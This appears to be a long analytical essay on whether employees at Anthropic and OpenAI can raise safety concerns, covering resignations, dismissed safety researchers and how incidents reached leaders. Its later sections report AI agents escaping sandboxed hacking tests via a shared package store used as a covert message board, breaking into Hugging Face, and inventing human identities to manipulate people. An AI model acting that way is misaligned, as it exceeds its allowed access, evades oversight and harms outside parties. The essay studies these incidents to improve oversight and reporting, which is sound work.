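Hubinger and Marks publicly supported a man who had just accused their employer of gambling with people's lives, about five weeks before Anthropic reportedly hoped to hold its IPO. Their chief executive responded by agreeing with the man too. There are no reports that the company punished either of them. Their colleagues could see all this, and it fits the case for candour well.

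The evidence would be stronger if these men had been silent before. Hubinger had already set out his fears in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he posted online under the name evhub in November 2025. He had written the original version for colleagues at Anthropic about a month earlier. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. The people he thanked for discussions and comments included Marks, Benton, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and Leike, who had joined the company after leaving OpenAI.

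That document may be the best public evidence that employees' worries reach leaders at Anthropic. An employee wrote a pessimistic assessment of the company's central problem, a founder discussed it with him, and he was then able to publish a version. It also shows that the people who backed Coxon had been discussing the subject together for almost a year, so they hardly needed permission from Coxon, or from Amodei in a television interview, to talk about it.

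All of them were also well placed to speak up. Hubinger and Marks lead teams and could easily find other work, so their example shows little about whether a new engineer whose visa depends on the job would do the same. Marks's remark that senior employees are the most concerned also needs some care, because he would get the same impression if junior staff were just as concerned but less willing to tell him.

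According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal views they had been hiding once they see others do so. Kuran's theory of such cascades seems to fit what Anthropic's staff told the public better than what they told each other. Coxon says executives expressed their fear in private and toned it down for the press. A colleague who already heard such fears at work would have learned little from the thread. Unlike the ten engineers in the threshold model, Anthropic's staff did not have to wait for somebody else to speak first, because the chief executive had done so years before.

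Hiring, rather than the talks, could explain much of this. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that presented itself as more concerned with safety, and people who apply to such a company are likely to be worried about AI before they hear Amodei speak. Public agreement also came from outside Anthropic. Paddo reports that two members of OpenAI's safety staff posted that the labs should slow down.

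In the replies that Nolan and Stanciuc quote, Coxon's colleagues Hubinger and Marks support him on points that Amodei also accepts. They agree that the danger is real and that nobody has a solution, but neither calls for a ban on improving models, and Hubinger defends his employer's intentions. A better test of whether employees can safely dissent would be whether someone who publicly said that Amodei was wrong to keep building still had the job a year later.

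### What can a critic do when the boss agrees?

Paddo is much less flattering and says Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". A critic can usually put some pressure on a leader who denies a danger by showing that he is wrong. If he admits the danger at once but continues as before, she has no secret to expose and can only dispute his judgement about what to do, which is his decision to make. President Johnson's doubting officials were in a similar position.

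Millions of people evidently did not know that researchers at the labs feared for everyone's lives until Coxon told them, and Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent made that hard to dismiss as one man's opinion. Coxon's fears would have been familiar inside Anthropic, which may help explain why someone with his views would resign publicly rather than write another entry in a Slack notebook, though he hasn't given that as his reason.

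Anthropic did let outside evaluators in, and in November it accepted a small restriction on how it uses its own models. Amodei presented both as his own proposals, and they fall well short of what Coxon asked for, but an employee who wanted the company to slow down got some of what she wanted. Anthropic made no concession on whether to stop, and the November essay was firmer against a pause than many critics had hoped.

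A leader's stated reasons can also give critics specific claims to dispute. Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". An employee can now argue about that belief instead of about his character. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence bears directly on it, although they could both be right, since building AI safely may be possible before anyone knows how to do it. But Amodei has not said what evidence would change his mind. The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February was closer to a test that staff could hold him to.

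The flattering and the unflattering accounts can both be true. Staff may feel safe telling Amodei that the company is moving too fast and also believe that it will make no difference. Sherf and colleagues found that believing you can have an effect predicts speaking up better than feeling safe does. If leaders are candid but concede nothing, staff might therefore argue a lot at first and less as the years pass, while the most worried people leave, whom Hirschman would have expected to go first.

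We can't tell from two well-known resignations at a company of thousands whether this is happening. Nolan observes that Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes before Coxon, and that most public criticism targeted OpenAI. Staff might have stayed because Amodei answers their arguments, or because their shares were about to become extremely valuable. Anthropic could learn more by asking employees in their third or fourth year whether they still bother to argue with Amodei, and what happened the last time they did.

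### Who noticed the escaping models?

All of this provides little evidence about faults that leaders don't know about. Anthropic had some such faults in the summer of 2026. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

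How that news travelled through Anthropic would be better evidence about upward safety reporting than all seven of Coxon's posts. An engineer may have seen something odd in a log and had the authority to stop the test herself, an automated monitor may have raised the alarm, or someone may have noticed weeks earlier and assumed that the security team knew. Fortune and Nolan describe what the models did and how the companies responded, but not who first noticed or how long the news took to reach someone who could act. A quick public announcement would be encouraging, but it wouldn't rule out that staff had known about the incident for a month before reporting it.

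In another incident that summer, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes it as an Anthropic incident. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) explains that it happened while the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing frontier models. Testers at the institute do not attend Amodei's talks or depend on him for promotion. If they were the first to spot the problem, that would support outside testing but would not show whether Anthropic's own staff speak up.

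The embedded evaluators could start to fill this gap. Amodei wants them to have access like an employee's, check whether companies keep to their safety practices, and report incidents. For each incident, they could establish when someone first noticed it, when that person told anyone with the power to stop the work, and what that person had heard from the chief executive on the subject. They also give staff another person to tell. Ruth could mention the missing records to an evaluator over lunch without going through her manager, but this would help only if the evaluator could reach someone within three weeks who was able to delay the release.

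## Do dismissals outweigh invitations to speak? The record at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, The New York Times reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was withdrawing support from a political group that his employees had criticised. The next day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. An OpenAI engineer deciding that week whether to raise a concern had reason to be encouraged by the first report but deterred by the second.

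### Arguing with Brockman

The political group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, an American campaign organisation that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It opposes candidates who favour stricter regulation of AI or limits on new data centres. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Brockman and his wife had promised it $50 million. OpenAI's workers seem to have had different preferences. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reported that their political donations were closer to those of Anthropic's staff.

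Employees also argued about politics on Slack. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a blog post about AI policy. Four months later, Brockman told staff that the super PAC was "so much of a distraction" and that he had no plans to give it the second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

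In its headline, the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm attributes the retreat to fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic (*خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك*, 2026). If so, staff had influence when they spoke up because they might leave, as Hirschman would have expected.

The employees got much of what they wanted, but Brockman did not concede that they were right, since a donation can be a distraction and still be a good idea. He already knew what the super PAC was for, so his critics were giving him their opinion of it rather than new information. The episode is good evidence that strategic dissent can succeed at OpenAI, at least when many people share it and have a rival employer nearby.

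Many also shared the view behind "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter that asked for ways to slow automated AI development. The three dismissed researchers say 394 OpenAI employees signed it, which would be nearly a third of all the signatures from frontier labs. In the threshold model, signing is much safer when so many others sign, because a company can hardly dismiss 394 people at once. The researchers have not accused OpenAI of punishing anyone for signing.

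The letter's effect is less clear. On 12 September, Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. That was not the letter's main request, and Amodei published a similar plan the same day, so competition with Anthropic probably explains the timing better than a letter from July does.

### Three researchers and two explanations

All three researchers OpenAI dismissed worked on safety. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, while it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable by humans. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use,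 and had coined the term "pacing".

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They added details in posts on X, quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| | What they say OpenAI told them | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
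| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked secrets | He never shared intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had needed access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident |

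Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He said nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. The three denied being the source of an article in The Information about a technique that might make models harder to monitor. They had also heard that colleagues were discussing a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

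More broadly, they complained that other employees were "left guessing where the line is" if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October. They feared that what OpenAI had said about them, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

OpenAI has consistently given a different reason. It first said that an investigation had confirmed the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. It told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with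 an outside evaluator.

OpenAI also gave NPR a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to the whole company on 7 October, the day before the letter came out. The leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to admit outside auditors, keep models easy to monitor and protect open discussion. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote.

### Could both sides be telling the truth?

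Both sides agree that Wang opened an executive's email and that Korbak and Balesni talked a great deal to outsiders. They disagree about whether these actions broke a rule and whether OpenAI would have objected if others had done the same. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers wrote that the company was making up its procedures during the investigation.

METR's visit does seem to have been improvised. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and asked for a fuller set. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove nearly anything non-public from what they published. For Korbak, who was closely involved, the line between helping the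 investigators and telling them too much may have changed from week to week. But Korbak could still have broken a clear rule, and OpenAI says there were other violations.

Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the messages. METR praised OpenAI in August for being very forthcoming, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. California's whistleblower law may offer little protection, because METR is not among the recipients it covers, though it might cover Balesni's conversations with board members.

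Neither account describes a straightforward upward safety report, in which one of the three told a leader about a hidden defect and was promptly dismissed for it. Balesni, quoted by ABC News, believes OpenAI dismissed them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", which is a broader accusation. If OpenAI's account is right, their colleagues can still report anything to their managers, but the effect on reporting depends on what those colleagues believe.

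### What Ruth would make of it

Suppose Ruth's own lab, which had always invited people to speak up, dismissed three safety researchers in this way. She would learn more from the dismissals than from the invitations. Companies that punish critics also invite people to speak up, but a company that welcomes criticism should have less reason to dismiss safety researchers abruptly and with little explanation.

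Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose an employee who reports a problem has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing her job if her lab is tolerant, and a 3 per cent chance if it punishes people for inconvenient safety work. She will report if she thinks the overall risk is below 0.5 per cent. At first she thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that her lab is the punishing kind. She then hears about the dismissals, which she considers five times as likely at a punishing lab as at a tolerant one.

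| What Ruth has heard | Chance that her lab punishes safety work | Her risk if she reports | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invitations to speak up | 5% | 0.25% | Yes |
| News of the dismissals | 21% | 0.70% | No |
| The same news, then a memo promising that concerns are welcome | 19% | 0.66% | No |
| The same news, then an independent finding in the lab's favour | 8% | 0.33% | Yes |

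In the second row, Ruth still thinks the lab is probably telling the truth. She keeps quiet because losing her job would be so bad for her that a one-in-five chance of the other explanation is enough to deter her. Any chance above about 14 per cent would be. A company can therefore convince most of its staff that its account of a dismissal is true and still hear less from them.

The memo hardly helps, because Ruth assumes that a punishing lab would send one nine times out of ten. She would need five such memos before she reported anything again, and then only if each were fresh evidence. They probably wouldn't be, since a leader willing to write one insincere memo would presumably write another. All the earlier invitations lose their force for the same reason. They may have reassured her when she had no reason to doubt them, but she now realises she would have heard them all at either kind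 of lab.

An independent finding works better because a lab that was punishing staff for speaking up would have trouble getting one. In the table, such a finding is assumed to be three times as likely if the lab is telling the truth as if it isn't. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee could examine the evidence and tell staff whether the three had broken written rules, and whether anyone else had done the same and kept their job. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details, such as privacy, possible lawsuits and the sensitivity of the information. But Balesni has invited the company to put its concerns to the three in writing, so it could presumably do that first.

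People at OpenAI know far more about this than Ruth does. Some had worked with the three for years, and any who had seen the three handle secrets carelessly would have learned from the news only to be careful with secrets. Others might have been more suspicious than Ruth from the start, perhaps because they remembered the exit agreements of 2024.

The news should also discourage some messages more than others. Ruth could still tell her manager about the missing records without talking to an outsider. But she would want to discuss her doubt about the test with specialists at other organisations who have seen models recognise a test. Balesni was such a specialist before he joined OpenAI, and the three described him as one of the first people to notice the problem. If Ruth no longer dares to call someone like him, she might never become confident enough in her suspicion to take it to her own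 leaders.

### How managers see people who challenge them

In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change how things are done, from supportive voice, which defends or strengthens current practice. Across three studies, managers rated employees who challenged them as worse performers than those who offered supportive voice, and were less inclined to back their ideas. Managers seemed to see the challengers as less loyal and more threatening.

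These findings suggest that managers at OpenAI could sincerely believe they were enforcing a rule while a researcher they dismissed sincerely believed they were punishing her for her opinions. Suppose two researchers send METR equally ambiguous messages, and one has spent the summer pressing leaders to slow down. If her managers already think she is disloyal, they may read her message as a breach and her colleague's as a slip. OpenAI's explanation does emphasise a kind of loyalty, since ABC News quotes the company as saying that its work requires "a high degree of trust". But employers say this about real breaches too, and Burris studied ratings and support for ideas, which are very different from dismissals.

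Burris's findings don't fit the super PAC, where challengers won. They fit the three researchers imperfectly, because OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The researchers proposed that OpenAI keep promises it had already made and preserve a culture it already claimed to have, and Burris might well have counted some of that as supportive.

The best way to detect such a bias would be to look at how OpenAI treated employees who did similar things but had never voiced criticism. If it overlooked their lapses, it would be hard to argue that the researchers' opinions played no part, but its account would be much more convincing if it dismissed them too.

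### The evaluators arrive

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors "much more limited access and scope". Outsiders can partly check this prediction.

The first half of this has not happened, since OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. The second half looks more accurate. Altman had promised evaluators the access of an employee, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting a separate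 commitment, the White House Accord.

Nothing shows that the dismissals caused the restrictions. A company that has just discovered agents roaming its network might limit visitors' access anyway.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes what one of the four will do. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo insisted on being able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so the public should at least learn what it could not examine. The assessors could also give OpenAI's employees someone new to talk to. But an employee who believes that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR may be wary of six more outsiders, even though OpenAI invited them.

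### Unheard or overruled

By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He wrote an essay for The Atlantic and told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

A broken culture could be one where people hide problems, or one where they report them and leaders release the product anyway. A better hotline would help only in the first case.

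Robinson's job makes him a better witness to how OpenAI used safety findings than to whether employees withheld them. Someone who puts together a safety report reads what other teams have found and learns which findings changed a decision and which were only written up, but he is less likely to learn about a fault that an engineer never mentioned. OpenAI's response also concerned its decisions more than its employees' willingness to speak up. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), the company said it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

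His resignation is therefore probably better evidence that leaders heard concerns and overruled them than that staff kept silent. The same is probably true of Jan Leike's resignation, and of Jacob Coxon's at Anthropic. Public resignations may overrepresent such cases, because people who have argued and lost know what they are angry about, while someone who kept a worry to herself has little to tell a journalist and may be embarrassed that she never raised it.

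### Who knew about the message board?

The summer's break-in at Hugging Face is a better test of whether reports of hidden faults reach leaders. By the three researchers' own account, OpenAI's staff could still raise safety concerns and disagree openly when it happened.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in sealed environments, where they were not supposed to reach the internet or one another. But the agents shared a store of software packages, which they turned into a message board by leaving notes for each other. They then used flaws in the store to get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face in search of help with their tests. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

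METR's terms did not cover how OpenAI had investigated the incident. The evidence on what staff knew beforehand comes mainly from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the software store |
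| 27 June | After an automatic alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After the store crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, fixed some flaws and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 and 20 July | Another alert led responders to evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

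Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen the essential warning sign more than six weeks before the break-in, and responders saw it again two weeks before. Yet in early July, according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

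The on-call staff investigated promptly and gave their opinion, which turned out to be wrong. That doesn't look like fear, and there is no sign that they were deferring to something a leader had said. The case resembles Columbia more than Nokia because the information reached people who could have acted on it, but they did not think it important enough. It is less clear what the team that noticed the board in May did about it. Its members may have told someone who wasn't concerned, or assumed that the security staff already knew, as people in the bystander experiments assumed about their colleagues.

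Hearing a leader's reasoning might have helped here. The tests were considered safe because the agents could not communicate or get online, and both assumptions had proved false by the end of May. Without knowing that argument, someone who saw agents leaving one another notes could think it merely curious. If leaders had explained the argument to everyone who ran or monitored the tests, the team might have realised that it had found a hole in the company's safety case. This is speculation, because what leaders had told those teams is not public. The example also supports explaining one particular argument to a few dozen people, which a fortnightly talk on strategy might never do.

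OpenAI's remedy is procedural. Automatic monitors now examine agents' reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under this rule, staff have to prove that an activity is harmless before it can continue, so an engineer's unproven suspicion is no longer overruled by default. At NASA, engineers had to prove that the foam was dangerous before anyone would take a photograph. OpenAI calculates that the monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

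The company is also writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must report and who may stop a test. These rules would have helped the on-call staff in June more than any encouragement to be brave. They would do less for an employee who notices something that isn't on the list, and the dismissals might make her more reluctant to pursue it.

### Before and after 1 October

No known measure compares how often OpenAI's staff reported safety problems before and after the dismissals. The three researchers had already left when they heard that colleagues were frightened, and frightened people were probably more likely to contact them. OpenAI has its own reasons to believe that nothing has changed. The number of reports to its hotline would be of little use even if it were public, because so much else happened that autumn. Staff had just watched their company's agents attack another firm, and many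 would have been looking for safety problems whatever they thought about Korbak.

The new monitors could provide a better measure, since they detect misbehaviour even when employees are afraid to report it. For each incident they flag, OpenAI could check whether an employee had noticed it first and, if so, reported it. Suppose employees had noticed 20 of the incidents flagged in the three months before the dismissals and reported 12, then noticed 20 in the next three months and reported only 6. That would suggest they had become more reluctant to report, although with such small numbers the drop could be chance. Faster monitors could also cause the drop by flagging incidents before employees had time to report them, so the comparison should include only incidents that an employee had known about for at least a day before they were flagged.
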